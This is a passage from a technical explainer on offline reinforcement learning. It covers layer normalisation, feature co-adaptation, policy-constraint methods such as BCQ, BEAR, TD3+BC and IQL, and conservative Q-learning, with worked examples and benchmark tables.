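| Weight normalisation | 35.0 | 42.5 |
| Layer normalisation | 72.7 | 66.5 |

Batch normalisation fails for a reason specific to value learning. It standardises each unit's output using the other examples in the training batch, but a critic's updates use recorded actions while its targets use the actor's actions, and the two groups have different statistics. *Mode-Dependent Rectification for Stable PPO Training* (2026) recounts that earlier research traced the failure to this mismatch, and that later designs made batch normalisation work by mixing the two groups or adding weight normalisation. *An Investigation of Batch Normalization in Off-Policy Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) compares two settings for the step that uses the critic to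 update the actor. Learning was stable with stored averages but badly damaged with fresh batch statistics.

In the hardest test of layer normalisation, Yue and colleagues kept a random 1% of the individual transitions in nine D4RL locomotion datasets. In a complete episode, the state that one transition leads to is the starting point of the next, so training can correct the value of at least one action there. In a 1% sample, the next transition is usually missing, so this correction is lost. All the popular offline algorithms they tested diverged, including those that restrict the policy or deliberately lower the values of untried actions, and their total scores over the nine tasks were only about 50 to 150 points.

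Layer normalisation raised the total score from 50 to 300 for conservative Q-learning (CQL), and from 70 to 228 for TD3+BC, a version of TD3 that also imitates recorded actions. These are large gains, but 300 points is only about 33 per task, while the best methods average above 90 with the full data. With all the data available, adding layer normalisation changed the scores very little, because the data already prevent the runaway error that it stops.

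### When levelling off is not enough

Layer normalisation alone can prevent divergence, but the agent may still choose bad actions. In the table of action lengths, the highest-valued actions lay almost at the corners of the action space with or without layer normalisation. A critic's values can level off outside the data yet remain higher than any value inside it, in which case the agent will prefer an untried action.

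*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* proposes two additions that lower the values outside the hull. One multiplies every reward by a large constant. This doesn't change which policy is best, but it forces the network to separate inputs more finely. For example, a staircase of five equal steps might approximate y = x between 0 and 1 with an error of at most 0.2. With five steps, the error for y = 5x is up to 1, and reducing it takes more steps. Layer normalisation prevents the network from fitting the larger values by scaling up its internal signals instead. In a small regression test with layer normalisation, increasing the scale from 1 to 100 weakened the kernel between a point at the edge of the data and points beyond it, so training raised the outside values less.

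The other addition is a penalty on infeasible actions, which no motor could carry out. If torques range from −1 to 1, the algorithm samples torques 100 to 2,000 times beyond those limits and trains the critic to give them the lowest possible return, r_min/(1 − γ), multiplied by the reward scale. With a minimum reward of −1 and a discount factor of 0.99, that is −100 before scaling. These distant low values make the critic's estimates slope downward at the edge of the data. The penalised actions are kept far from the real ones because placing them close to the limits lowered performance.

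The resulting algorithm, PARS, averaged 81.6 over eight AntMaze datasets, compared with 60.6 for the best earlier methods tested. On the two datasets from the largest maze, it scored 66.4 and 51.4, while no earlier method tested exceeded 22.4. PARS also uses several critics at once, so not all of the margin comes from the shape of the values. But adding the penalty to an algorithm that never evaluates untried actions during training made almost no difference, which fits the explanation.

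PARS treats distant actions as worse than the best recorded ones, because the data can't show otherwise. This doesn't make its predictions of their values any more accurate, and a better action outside the hull may go undiscovered. The assumption could be wrong even in the regression test, where the target function rises steadily with distance from the centre. If the same formula held outside the data, the rising extrapolation that the paper counts as a severe overestimate would have been correct.

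### Feature co-adaptation

Q-values can look stable while the network that produces them deteriorates. In *DR3*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) studied a critic's features φ(s, a), which are the outputs of its last hidden layer and are combined in a weighted sum to give the Q-value. During offline training, the features of a state-action pair and those of the next pair can become increasingly aligned or grow larger, so their dot product φ(s, a) · φ(s′, a′) keeps rising. The researchers call this feature co-adaptation.

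In one experiment, critics were trained on 1% of the recorded experience from two Atari games, using four kinds of target. The dot products stayed low when the target was the actual return from the episode, and also when it bootstrapped from the recorded next action. They rose continually under Q-learning. They also rose when the next action was a fresh sample from the behaviour policy, which may differ from the action recorded at that step. An action can therefore make the dot products rise because it is absent from the dataset, even if it is typical of the policy that produced the data. Average Q-values under Q-learning levelled off while its dot products kept growing.

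Kumar and colleagues explain this through the noise in gradient descent. A large network can fit its targets with many different sets of weights, and noisy training drifts among them. In ordinary supervised learning, the drift favours weights for which the output is not very sensitive to small changes. In value learning, under simplifying assumptions, it favours low values of

Σ ‖∇Q(s, a)‖² − γ ∇Q(s, a) · ∇Q(s′, a′).

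The first term is the usual penalty on high sensitivity. The second is subtracted, so training favours a large dot product between the gradients at consecutive state-action pairs. When the data contain both pairs, the first term penalises large gradients at each and so limits the second term. When the next action is absent from the data, nothing limits the gradient at that pair, and the dot product can grow.

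That dot product of gradients is the tangent kernel's cross term, and the dot product of features is the last layer's contribution to it. Kumar and colleagues prove that value learning with fixed features fails to converge if the dot products between the features of consecutive pairs, summed over the data, are at least 1/γ times the summed squared lengths of the recorded features. For a single transition, this is the same condition under which self-excitation stops the error from shrinking. With γ = 0.9 and G(x, x) = 1, the error stops shrinking when the cross term reaches about 1.11.

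DR3 adds the sum of the feature dot products to the training loss as a penalty. Across 17 Atari games with 5% of the data, it raised the average score during training from 78.1 to 105.7 for CQL and from 25.9 to 60.2 for REM. Performance still declined with long training, but more slowly.

Yue and colleagues accept the link between degraded features and diverging values but dispute the noise theory's explanation of it. That theory assumes that training has brought the loss almost to zero, which they say rarely happens. They blame the way an unnormalised network extrapolates, which doesn't require that assumption. They also tried the DR3 penalty on AntMaze with Diffusion Q-learning, tuned its strength and found no real improvement.

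Their objection is stronger for runs in which values diverge than for the Atari experiments. Kumar and colleagues started DQN and CQL from a good critic with low dot products and continued training. Performance fell at once and the dot products rose, while the loss stayed generally small, as their theory requires. Exploding values also don't easily explain why a policy gets worse while its average values hold steady. In both failures, updating the value of a recorded pair seems to change the value of its successor too much, and this may well have more than one cause.

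### Where the theory stops

The analysis by Yue and colleagues assumes that targets come from the current network, whereas practical algorithms usually compute them from a slowly updated average of past networks, which delays the feedback. The growth laws apply only after a critical point at which the preferred actions and the direction of the kernel stabilize. Yue and colleagues observed such a point in all their environments but could not explain why it exists. They restrict the theory to offline learning because new experience in online learning keeps changing the kernel.

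Some of the same behaviour nevertheless appears in agents that collect their own data. When Yue and colleagues removed the averaged target network from Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a widely used online algorithm, its scores stayed near zero on two walking and hopping tasks. Adding layer normalisation restored normal performance without the averaged network.

Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, studied SAC with very wide, unnormalised critics and several training updates per environment step. Values exploded in many runs, and in all 72 of the exploding runs to which they fitted curves, growth was slower than exponential, as the theory predicts for networks trained with Adam. The share of inactive units in the critic's last hidden layer did not predict which runs would fail. On one running task, more than three-quarters of these units had gone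 inactive, yet the agent kept improving and its values stayed bounded. However, in the two settings where only some runs exploded, a fall, after learning had begun, in the effective rank of that layer's features (roughly, the number of independent directions they use) predicted failure about as well as early growth in the values did.

Bu and colleagues then trained 32 pairs of agents on a two-legged walking task, with and without layer normalisation. An automatic check stopped runs whose training loss or values exploded. It stopped 17 of the 32 plain runs and none of the normalised ones. But in the 15 pairs where neither run was stopped, the median return was about 85 with normalisation and 252 without. The runs lasted only 80,000 steps, so slower learning could explain some of the gap. Network size also mattered. At 16 updates per step, all 10 runs with critics 2,048 units wide exploded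 within 30,000 steps, while none of the 24 runs with the standard 256 units and smaller training batches exploded within 40,000.

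## Keeping the policy close to actions in the data

Layer normalisation limits how far a false value can grow, but that value can still enter the training targets. A more direct remedy is to restrict which actions the algorithm evaluates. The main methods differ in how strictly they exclude untried actions and how freely the agent can choose among the recorded ones.

### Batch-constrained Q-learning

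Fujimoto and colleagues proposed the simplest restriction in the same paper that named extrapolation error. With values in a table, the target becomes

r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum runs only over actions that the dataset records in s′.

In the earlier example, state s₁ had a recorded action worth 1 and an untried action with a false estimate of 5. The restricted maximum excludes the 5, so the move into s₁ gets its correct target of 0.9. The agent then chooses the recorded action in s₀ that gives a reward of 2, which is the most it can get there.

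The rule works only if every state used in a target has at least one recorded action. Fujimoto and colleagues call a dataset coherent if every next state in it either ends the episode or is also the starting state of a recorded transition. A dataset of complete episodes always meets this condition, but a random sample of single transitions usually doesn't.

In a deterministic environment with a coherent dataset, the algorithm provably finds the best policy that uses only recorded state-action pairs, and its value estimates for that policy are exact. The policy is at least as good as the behaviour policy from every state in the data, provided the data include every action the behaviour policy takes.

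A policy restricted to actions in the data can do better than any single episode. Suppose one episode runs from a start through a junction to a dead end, while another runs from a different start through the same junction to a prize. No episode connects the first start to the prize, but the data contain every step of that route. At the junction, the step towards the prize has the highest value, and bootstrapping carries that value back to the first start. Researchers call this stitching.

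The guarantee doesn't cover environments with random outcomes, where the algorithm can still overrate a recorded action that happened to do well in a few attempts.

### From a table to a network

In continuous control, allowing only the actions recorded in a state would usually leave one action and reduce the method to imitation. The deep version, BCQ, instead learns which actions are likely in similar states. It uses a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that turns a state and some random numbers into an action resembling the recorded ones. To compute a target, BCQ takes these steps in the next state s′:

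1. It draws n actions from this generative model. Fujimoto and colleagues used n = 10.
2. A second network adjusts each action by an amount between −Φ and Φ. Training pushes these adjustments towards higher critic estimates.
3. Two critics evaluate each adjusted action. BCQ adds 0.75 of the lower estimate to 0.25 of the higher one, so estimates of 4 and 8 give 5.
4. The largest of the ten results goes into the target.

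When the agent acts, it generates and adjusts ten actions in the same way, then takes the one that the first critic rates highest.

The number of sampled actions n and the perturbation limit Φ determine whether BCQ behaves more like imitation or Q-learning. With n = 1 and Φ = 0, the agent takes one sample from its model of the data. If Φ covers the whole range of actions and n grows without limit, the agent can choose whichever action the critic rates highest, as in ordinary Q-learning. A large n can cause extrapolation error even when Φ is zero, because a generative model gives some probability to unusual actions, and taking the maximum over many samples will select those that the critic overrates.

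In the final-buffer, concurrent and imitation experiments described earlier, BCQ was the only algorithm that always matched or beat the behaviour policy. In a fourth experiment, Fujimoto and colleagues used 100,000 transitions from an expert that acted at random 30% of the time and had noise added to its other actions. Imitation and standard deep reinforcement learning both did poorly, while BCQ clearly outperformed the noisy expert. With clean expert data, plain imitation did better than BCQ.

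Raising Φ on the expert data lowered performance and made the values less stable, as expected if the extra freedom let the agent choose overrated actions. BCQ also depends on the quality of its generative model. With slightly different settings, BCQ sometimes became unstable on a running task after at least 750,000 updates. Fujimoto and colleagues suspect that the generative model failed to keep its actions close to the data.

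Atari games have few enough actions that BCQ can consider every one without sampling. Fujimoto and colleagues, in their Atari benchmark, trained a network to predict the behaviour policy's action probabilities. Their version of BCQ divides each probability by the largest one and excludes actions whose ratio is below a threshold. If the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the ratios are 1, 0.5 and 0.17, so a threshold of 0.3 excludes the third action. The method becomes Q-learning when the threshold is 0 and imitation when it is near 1.

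On the single-policy data on which DQN, QR-DQN and REM had done poorly, this version matched or outperformed the agent that collected the data, even when that agent ran without its random actions. Fujimoto and colleagues compare the result to robust imitation learning and concede that matching the behaviour policy is often not enough.

### Support and density

Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, argued that BCQ's constraint is too tight because it makes the policy choose each action about as often as it occurs in the data (its density). To avoid untried actions, a policy only has to stay within the data's support, the set of actions that occur with more than negligible probability.

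Suppose a behaviour policy chooses equally among ten actions, where one gives a reward of 10 and the rest give 0. A policy that matches the behaviour policy's density receives an average reward of 1. If the policy only has to stay within the behaviour policy's support, it can always take the best action, which the data cover well, and receive 10.

A moderately strict density constraint reduces reward by a moderate amount. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a common measure of how much two densities differ. Always choosing the best of the ten actions gives a divergence of about 2.3 from the behaviour policy. If the constraint limits the divergence to 0.51, the agent can choose the best action only about half the time, and it earns 5.

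Kumar and colleagues derive a bound that shows what a constraint gains and loses. In simplified notation, the average error in the final values is at most

γ/(1 − γ)² × [Cδ + ((1 − γ)/γ)α].

Here δ is the error in fitting the targets, C measures how far the permitted policies can take the agent from the states in the data, and α is the most value that one update can lose by excluding better actions. Permitting more policies raises C and lowers α. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bound multiplies Cδ by 9,900 and α by 100, so it is more useful for understanding the trade-off than for predicting the size of real errors.

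A grid example illustrates the trade-off between limiting errors and finding a good policy. The agent should travel from the top left to the bottom left, but the behaviour policy usually heads for the bottom right. Unrestricted Q-learning spreads large errors from rarely tried moves into parts of the grid that the data covers well. Evaluating only the behaviour policy avoids most of these errors but gives the values of a policy that usually goes to the wrong corner. Allowing any move that appears often enough in the data limits the errors and still lets the agent find a good route.

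Their algorithm, BEAR, trains an actor to maximise the lowest estimate from several critics while keeping its actions within the support. It measures the distance from the data with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares how similar actions are within each of two sets with how similar they are between the sets. With many samples, MMD detects any difference in density. BEAR uses only about five, which are usually too few to show how often each action occurs but can still reveal actions far from the data. In simulations with ten or fewer samples, the MMD between a bell-shaped distribution and a flat one over the same range was slightly lower than the MMD between two sets drawn from the bell-shaped distribution. Widening the flat distribution increased the distance.

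Kumar and colleagues tested BEAR on simulated robots with a million transitions from each of three kinds of behaviour policy:

| Behaviour policy | TD3, no constraint | BCQ | BEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Often good | Poor | Good |
| Partly trained | Far below BEAR | Far below BEAR, often close to imitation | Best |
| Near-optimal | Fails | Good | Matches the behaviour policy |

TD3's success on random data supports the explanation based on untried actions, since a uniformly random policy leaves no action out of distribution. To test whether a learned policy should match the density of actions in the data or only stay within their support, Kumar and colleagues replaced MMD with a KL constraint. The KL constraint worked on near-optimal data, but the values often diverged on data from partly trained policies. Even after extensive tuning, it did worse than MMD on the hopping and walking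 tasks, though it did well on a running task.

MMD has little theoretical justification as a support constraint. *Uncertainty Weighted Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) criticizes the case for it as mostly empirical and reports unstable value estimates on some narrow datasets. Kumar and colleagues themselves note that BEAR's performance sometimes declines in long training runs.

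### One added term

BCQ and BEAR both need a model of the behaviour policy. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, asked how much of this machinery was necessary. Their method, TD3+BC, adds one term for imitation, or behaviour cloning, to TD3's actor update. For a recorded state s and action a, the actor chooses π(s) to maximise

λQ(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)².

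The first term rewards actions that the critic rates highly, and the second penalises distance from the recorded action. The critic's update is the same as in TD3, whose pair of critics already limits overestimation, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

The two terms need a common scale. If actions range from −1 to 1, the penalty in each dimension is at most 4, while Q-values can be in the thousands if the rewards are large. Fujimoto and Gu therefore set

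λ = 2.5 / (average |Q| over a batch of recorded pairs).

Multiplying every reward by 100 then does not change the balance. Rescaling each state variable to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 also helps on many tasks.

For a single action dimension, if the critic's estimate rises by k for each unit of action, the actor's best choice is a + λk/2, where a is the recorded action. In the earlier motor example, the recorded torque is 0.3 and the critic's estimate has a false upward slope of 4. If the average Q-value is 100, λ is 0.025 and the actor chooses 0.35 instead of the maximum torque of 1. If the slope were 40, it would choose 0.8. The penalty only discourages untried actions, so a steep enough error can overcome it.

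Fujimoto and Gu compared the methods on 15 D4RL datasets for three simulated robots. The table averages each method's scores over the robots. CQL, which lowers the value estimates of untried actions, is the main alternative to constraining the policy.

| Source of data | Imitation | CQL | TD3+BC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 4.2 | 11.7 | 7.5 |
| Partly trained policy | 26.0 | 46.3 | 74.0 |
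| Replay buffer of a learning agent | 20.9 | 28.8 | 33.3 |
| Mixture of partly trained and expert | 56.4 | 68.9 | 103.7 |
| Expert | 90.9 | 99.1 | 107.9 |

The CQL scores come from a rerun of its published code and are lower than those its developers reported, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. Fisher-BRC, a more complicated method that also trains a generative model, had almost the same total score as TD3+BC. Training took 39 minutes for TD3+BC and more than four hours for CQL. Changing TD3+BC's constant from 2.5 to other values between 2 and 3 barely affected scores, but values of 1 or 4 hurt performance on some tasks.

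Fujimoto and Gu found that, with every offline algorithm they examined, the same trained policy could do well in one episode and badly in the next. Average scores hide this instability, which was much less common in policies trained online. They suspect that the policies generalise poorly to states absent from the data. An agent can still reach such states even if its actions stay close to the recorded ones.

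### Implicit Q-learning

The actor in TD3+BC still supplies actions for the critic's targets, and some of these may be untried. The simplest way to rule this out is to use the next recorded action, a′, in the target r + γQ(s′, a′). But this learns the value of the behaviour policy, including its mistakes. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) introduced a way to estimate the value of the best recorded actions while evaluating only recorded ones.

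Their method, IQL, replaces the average with an expectile. The average of some numbers is the value m that minimises the sum of squared differences (x − m)². An expectile minimises the same sum, but gives weight τ to numbers above m and weight 1 − τ to numbers below it. Setting the derivative to zero gives

τ × (total distance to numbers above m) = (1 − τ) × (total distance to numbers below m).

Suppose the data contain three equally common actions in a state, with Q-values of 2, 4 and 9. For an expectile between 4 and 9, the condition is

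τ(9 − m) = (1 − τ)[(m − 2) + (m − 4)],

so m = (6 + 3τ)/(2 − τ).

| τ | Expectile |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.00, the average |
| 0.7 | 6.23 |
| 0.9 | 7.91 |
| 0.99 | 8.88 |

As τ approaches 1, the expectile approaches 9, the value of the best recorded action. A false estimate of 50 for a fourth, untried action would not change the result, because the calculation never uses that estimate.

With continuous states, IQL trains a network V(s) to estimate the expectile. Each state may have only one recorded action, but the network fits many similar states at once, so its output reflects the range of actions recorded in states near s. IQL therefore still relies on generalisation between states.

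A high expectile can also mistake luck for a good choice. Suppose an action wins 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing, so that its true value is 1. The expectile of its outcomes with τ = 0.9 is 5. To avoid this error, IQL uses two updates:

- V(s) moves towards the τ-expectile of Q(s, a) over recorded actions.
- Q(s, a) moves towards the ordinary average of r + γV(s′) over recorded outcomes.

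The expectile thus favours good actions, while the average accounts for chance outcomes. Kostrikov and colleagues show that, if the fit is perfect, V never exceeds the optimal value of the best supported action, and that as τ approaches 1, V approaches the best value attainable with supported actions. With real networks and few records, the averages in the second update can still be wrong.

These updates produce values but no policy. IQL extracts one by imitating the recorded actions with unequal weights, a method known as advantage-weighted regression. Each recorded action gets the weight

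exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s))).

In the example above, with τ = 0.7, V(s) is 6.23. If β = 0, the three actions get equal weight and the policy imitates the data. With β = 0.1, the best action gets 48% of the weight, and with β = 1 it gets 99%. Training the policy doesn't affect the values, so it can happen after the values are learned.

*Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) describes another option, which is to train the policy with a loss like TD3+BC's. This loss evaluates the critic on the policy's own actions, some of which may be untried. The policy may then learn to choose an action whose value is overestimated, but the overestimate can't enter the value targets. Even a policy trained with weighted imitation is a network, so it may produce untried actions when it runs.

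### Mazes and stitching

Robot locomotion data are a weak test of how well a method can join parts of different trajectories. Kostrikov and colleagues note that a simple method, which learns the behaviour policy's values and then improves the policy once, often works on these data. It does very poorly in mazes where the agent must join trajectories.

For example, suppose that in state A the agent can stop and earn 2, or continue to state J without a reward. In J, 10% of the recorded actions earn 10 and the rest earn nothing, so the behaviour policy's value for J is 1. Continuing from A is then worth 0.9 after discounting, so after one round of policy improvement the agent stops in A. But an agent that chooses well in J can earn 10 there, which makes continuing worth 9.

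IQL gets this right only if τ is high enough. With τ = 0.7, its value for J is about 2.06, so continuing is worth 1.85 and the agent still stops. With τ = 0.9, J's value is 5 and continuing is worth 4.5, so the agent continues. IQL's estimates therefore still depend on how often an action occurs, although this dependence disappears in the limit as τ approaches 1.

Yue and colleagues compared several methods on the AntMaze tasks, whose data include many poor trajectories. Diffusion Q-learning (Diffusion-QL) replaces the simple policy in TD3+BC with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an action over several steps. Each score is an average over the last ten checkpoints, except in the final column.

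| Maze and data | TD3+BC | IQL | Diffusion-QL | Diffusion-QL, best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, single route | 40.2 | 87.5 | 95.6 | 96.0 |
| Small, "diverse" | 58.0 | 62.2 | 69.5 | 84.0 |
| Medium, "play" | 0.2 | 71.2 | 0.0 | 79.8 |
| Medium, "diverse" | 0.0 | 70.0 | 6.4 | 82.0 |
| Large, "play" | 0.0 | 39.6 | 1.6 | 49.0 |
| Large, "diverse" | 0.0 | 47.5 | 4.4 | 61.7 |

TD3+BC did well on locomotion but almost never solved the medium or large mazes. IQL often solved them, which suggests that learning values only from recorded actions matters more when rewards are distant and good routes are scattered across the data. Diffusion-QL's best checkpoints beat IQL in every maze, but its performance usually collapsed later in training, and researchers can't tell from offline data alone when to stop.

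### The cost of constraining the policy

If the recorded behaviour is poor, staying close to it can prevent the agent from improving. Yue and colleagues tested this by varying the weight of Diffusion-QL's imitation term from 0.5 to 10 in the large maze with "play" data. At 0.5, the agent began to solve the maze, but its values then diverged and its score fell to zero. At 10, the values did not diverge, but the agent copied the poor data too closely to solve the maze and also scored zero.

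They then added layer normalisation to the critic and kept the weight at 0.5. The values stayed stable and the agent performed consistently well. Across all six AntMaze datasets, this version averaged 80.8, compared with 63.0 for IQL and 29.6 for the original Diffusion-QL. Yue and colleagues conclude that a strong constraint had been compensating for an unstable critic, but had considerably reduced performance.

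This is good evidence against strong imitation penalties on poor data, though the detailed experiment used one dataset and three training runs per setting. The successful version still had an imitation term, so the experiment doesn't show that constraints are unnecessary. IQL also reached useful scores in the same maze without evaluating untried actions in its value updates, so a tight penalty and an unstable critic are not the only options.

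How much a constraint harms performance also depends on what the poor data contain. If good actions are rare but present, a support constraint permits them and IQL can favour them, while a density constraint limits how often the agent can choose them. If good actions are absent, any method that stays within the data rules them out. *Uncertainty Weighted Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* argues more broadly that BEAR's constraint prevents the critic from learning to generalise beyond the dataset. Supporters of constraints can reply that the dataset cannot be used to check whether such generalisation is right. In deterministic environments, the tabular rule guarantees that the agent does no worse than the behaviour it learned from, a guarantee that an unconstrained agent lacks.

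### More expressive policies

Some of the cost comes from how a method represents the data rather than from the constraint itself. Consider again the drivers who steer left or right around a tree, recorded as −1 and +1 in nearly identical states. If both are equally common, the average TD3+BC penalty for steering x is

½(x + 1)² + ½(x − 1)² = x² + 1.

This is smallest at x = 0, so the penalty favours driving into the tree, which nobody in the data did. A diffusion model can represent left and right as separate choices without favouring their average. Using such a model is the main change in Diffusion-QL, but the collapse in the mazes shows that a better model of the data doesn't by itself keep the critic stable.

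More recent work often combines a more expressive policy with IQL's values. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Skills* (2025) uses IQL's value updates and weighted imitation in a method built on diffusion and skills, which are reusable stretches of behaviour. *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026) uses a flow policy, which turns random noise into actions in one step instead of through the repeated computation of a diffusion model. It learns values with IQL's expectile and gives 0.7 as a typical setting for τ. These methods change how the agent represents and generates behaviour, but they still protect against false values in the targets in the way Kostrikov and colleagues introduced in 2021.

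## Lowering the estimated value of untried actions

A policy constraint keeps the agent away from an overrated action but doesn't correct the critic's estimate of it. Kumar and colleagues measured this remaining error in the paper that introduced conservative Q-learning (CQL). They trained BEAR, a policy-constraint method, on data from an expert hopper, sampled random actions in recorded states, and compared the highest estimate among them with the estimate for the recorded action. The highest random-action estimate was larger throughout training, the gap kept growing, and BEAR's performance eventually fell. CQL lowers the estimates themselves. When they trained with CQL, the recorded action generally had the higher estimate, and performance didn't decline.

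### The loss, term by term

For a record with state s, logged action a_D and target y, CQL trains the critic to minimise

α[log Σ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_D)] + ½[Q(s, a_D) − y]²,

where the sum runs over all actions available in s. The last term is the usual squared difference between the estimate and its target. The bracket after α is the penalty, and α sets its strength.

The log of the summed exponentials is a smooth substitute for the maximum. For three actions with estimates of 1, 3 and 0, it is 3.17, close to the maximum of 3. Minimising it lowers every estimate, and the highest ones most. Subtracting Q(s, a_D) from the quantity being minimised pushes the logged action's estimate up.

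Suppose the logged action has an estimated value of 1 and two untried actions have estimates of 3 and 0. The exponentials of these estimates are 2.72, 20.09 and 1, which sum to 23.80. The penalty lowers each action's estimate in proportion to its exponential's share of that sum, and raises the logged action's estimate with a weight of 1.

| Action | Estimate | Share of the sum | Net push from the penalty |
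|---|---|---|---|
| Logged | 1 | 0.11 | Up 0.89 |
| Untried | 3 | 0.84 | Down 0.84 |
| Untried | 0 | 0.04 | Down 0.04 |

The penalty therefore acts mostly on the estimate that would have entered the next target, whether or not that estimate is false. If the untried action really were worth 3, the penalty would lower its estimate just as fast.

When the values are stored in a table, the logged action's value settles at y + α(1 − share), where the upward push balances the squared error's pull toward the target y. With α = 1 and a share of 0.11, the value is 0.89 above the target. As the untried actions' values fall, the logged action's share approaches 1 and this excess disappears. Nothing balances the downward push on the untried actions' values, so they keep falling, but more and more slowly.

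For continuous actions, CQL estimates the sum from sampled actions. Kumar and colleagues report that the method adds about 20 lines of code to a standard algorithm such as SAC, and it needs no model of the behaviour policy.

### What the theorems guarantee

Kumar and colleagues prove their main results for two simpler losses, with values stored in a table. The plain penalty lowers the average Q-value under some chosen distribution of actions, μ. The balanced penalty also raises the average Q-value of the recorded actions. Write β(a|s) for how often the data contain action a in state s. Without sampling error, each update sets Q(s, a) to

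- its target minus α × μ(a|s)/β(a|s), with the plain penalty;
- its target minus α × [μ(a|s)/β(a|s) − 1], with the balanced penalty.

Suppose the behaviour policy chose two actions 80% and 20% of the time, and the new policy reverses these proportions. Setting μ to the new policy gives these changes in one update:

| Penalty | Common action | Rare action | Average under the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
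| Plain | −0.25α | −4α | −3.25α |
| Balanced | +0.75α | −3α | −2.25α |

The plain penalty lowers both estimates, and the theorem guarantees that the estimate for every action in the recorded states is at or below its true value. The balanced penalty can leave the estimate for a common action too high. It guarantees only that the average estimate over the actions the policy takes is not too high. This weaker guarantee is enough for comparing policies, and the estimates are closer to the true values. They can still be far too low, because bootstrapping accumulates the shortfall from later states. If the penalty lowers the value of every state by 2.25α and the discount factor is 0.99, the total shortfall is 225α.

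With limited data, α must also be large enough to outweigh sampling error, which shrinks with the square root of the number of records. The loss CQL uses in practice has a similar guarantee if the policy changes slowly. Kumar and colleagues therefore gave the actor a much lower learning rate than the critic.

The proofs assume that μ gives no probability to actions missing from the data. To simplify the derivation, Kumar and colleagues also assume that the data contain every action in every recorded state. Without this second assumption, β(a|s) can be zero, which leaves the ratio μ/β undefined. The theorems therefore cover rarely tried actions but not the untried ones that the method is mainly meant to handle. This omission is harmless when values are stored in a table, because an untried action's estimate falls without limit. In a neural network, lowering that estimate also shifts the estimates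 of recorded actions. Kumar and colleagues extend the results to linear models and some neural networks, but leave a rigorous analysis of deep networks to future work. The guarantees also apply only to states in the data.

Another theorem in the CQL paper shows that the balanced penalty works much like a constraint on the policy, because using it is equivalent to maximising the return under the recorded transitions minus a penalty that grows as the new policy's action probabilities depart from the behaviour policy's. In the earlier example, the behaviour policy chooses equally among ten actions, one of which gives a reward of 10. With α = 1, the best policy for a single decision chooses the rewarded action 55% of the time, for an average reward of 5.5. The average falls to 1.9 with α = 5 and reaches the full 10 with α = 0.5 or less. In that setting, CQL has the same drawback as a density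 constraint, even though it never models the density.

### Predicted and actual returns

Kumar and colleagues used three hopper datasets to test the lower bound with neural networks. They compared the value each critic predicted with the return its policy earned. The table gives the predicted value minus the actual discounted return, so a positive number is an overestimate.

| Method | Partly trained and expert data | Mixed data | Partly trained data |
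|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | −43 | −11 | −7 |
| CQL with the plain penalty | −151 | −23 | −157 |
| BEAR | 66 | 1,399 | 4 |
| Lowest of 2 critics | 3.7 million | 15 million | 26 trillion |
| Lowest of 20 critics | 24,050 | 2,470 | 885,000 |

For scale, an expert hopper earns an undiscounted return of about 3,234. Taking the lowest estimate from several critics, a form of pessimism based on their disagreement, reduced the error, but it remained enormous. CQL's estimates were below the true return every time, and by less than the plain penalty's, as the theory predicts. These are averages over recorded states on one robot, so they don't establish a lower bound for each action or for states outside the data.

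In the benchmark comparisons, CQL's advantage was largest when the data came from a mix of very different policies. The middle column gives the highest score among SAC, BEAR and two other policy-constraint methods.

| Task and data | Imitation | Best of the four other methods | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged runner, partly trained | 36.1 | 45.5 | 44.4 |
| Hopper, partly trained | 29.0 | 47.6 | 58.0 |
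| Two-legged runner, random and expert | 1.3 | 53.0 | 92.5 |
| Hopper, random and expert | 10.1 | 11.1 | 110.5 |
| Walker, random and expert | 0.7 | 2.7 | 91.1 |
| Medium maze, "play" | 0.0 | 0.0 | 61.2 |
| Large maze, "play" | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.8 |
| Robot hand turning a pen, human demonstrations | 34.4 | 8.1 | 37.5 |

A few of the published margins are doubtful. On two other walker datasets, all five rival methods have identical scores, which looks like a copying error.

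CQL also did well on Atari games when data were scarce. Trained on 1% of a DQN agent's recorded experience, it scored 14,012 on Q*bert, compared with 384 for QR-DQN and 343 for REM. With 10%, it still scored much higher than both on Q*bert and Breakout, but lower than REM on Seaquest and lower than QR-DQN on Asterix.

### Why data on one good policy can be enough

CQL needs a large penalty to be safe, but pessimism can leave the learned policy worse than the best one. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) showed in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* that a pessimistic learner's shortfall depends only on how well the data cover the best policy.

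Suppose an agent must make a single decision using recorded data. One action has a true average reward of 1 and was tried 100 times. Twenty other actions have a true average of 0 and were tried once each. Every recorded reward includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The good action's recorded average will be close to 1, but there is about a 97% chance that at least one of the other twenty actions has a higher recorded reward. An agent that picks the highest recorded average will therefore nearly always pick an action whose true average is 0.

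This is the bias that comes from taking the maximum of noisy estimates. Jin and colleagues call it spurious correlation because the same data determine both the choice of action and the error in its average.

Their remedy subtracts a penalty from each average to reflect its uncertainty. Suppose the penalty is 3 divided by the square root of the number of attempts. The good action's score falls by 0.3 to about 0.7, while every other action's score falls by 3. A worthless action now outscores the good one only if its single attempt returned more than about 3.7, and the chance that this happened for any of the twenty is about 0.2%.

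The general argument needs the penalty to be at least as large as the error for every action. In this example, that happens about 94% of the time. When it does, no penalised score exceeds the true value, and the following chain holds:

true value of the chosen action
≥ its penalised score
≥ the penalised score of the best action
≥ the true value of the best action − 2 × the best action's penalty.

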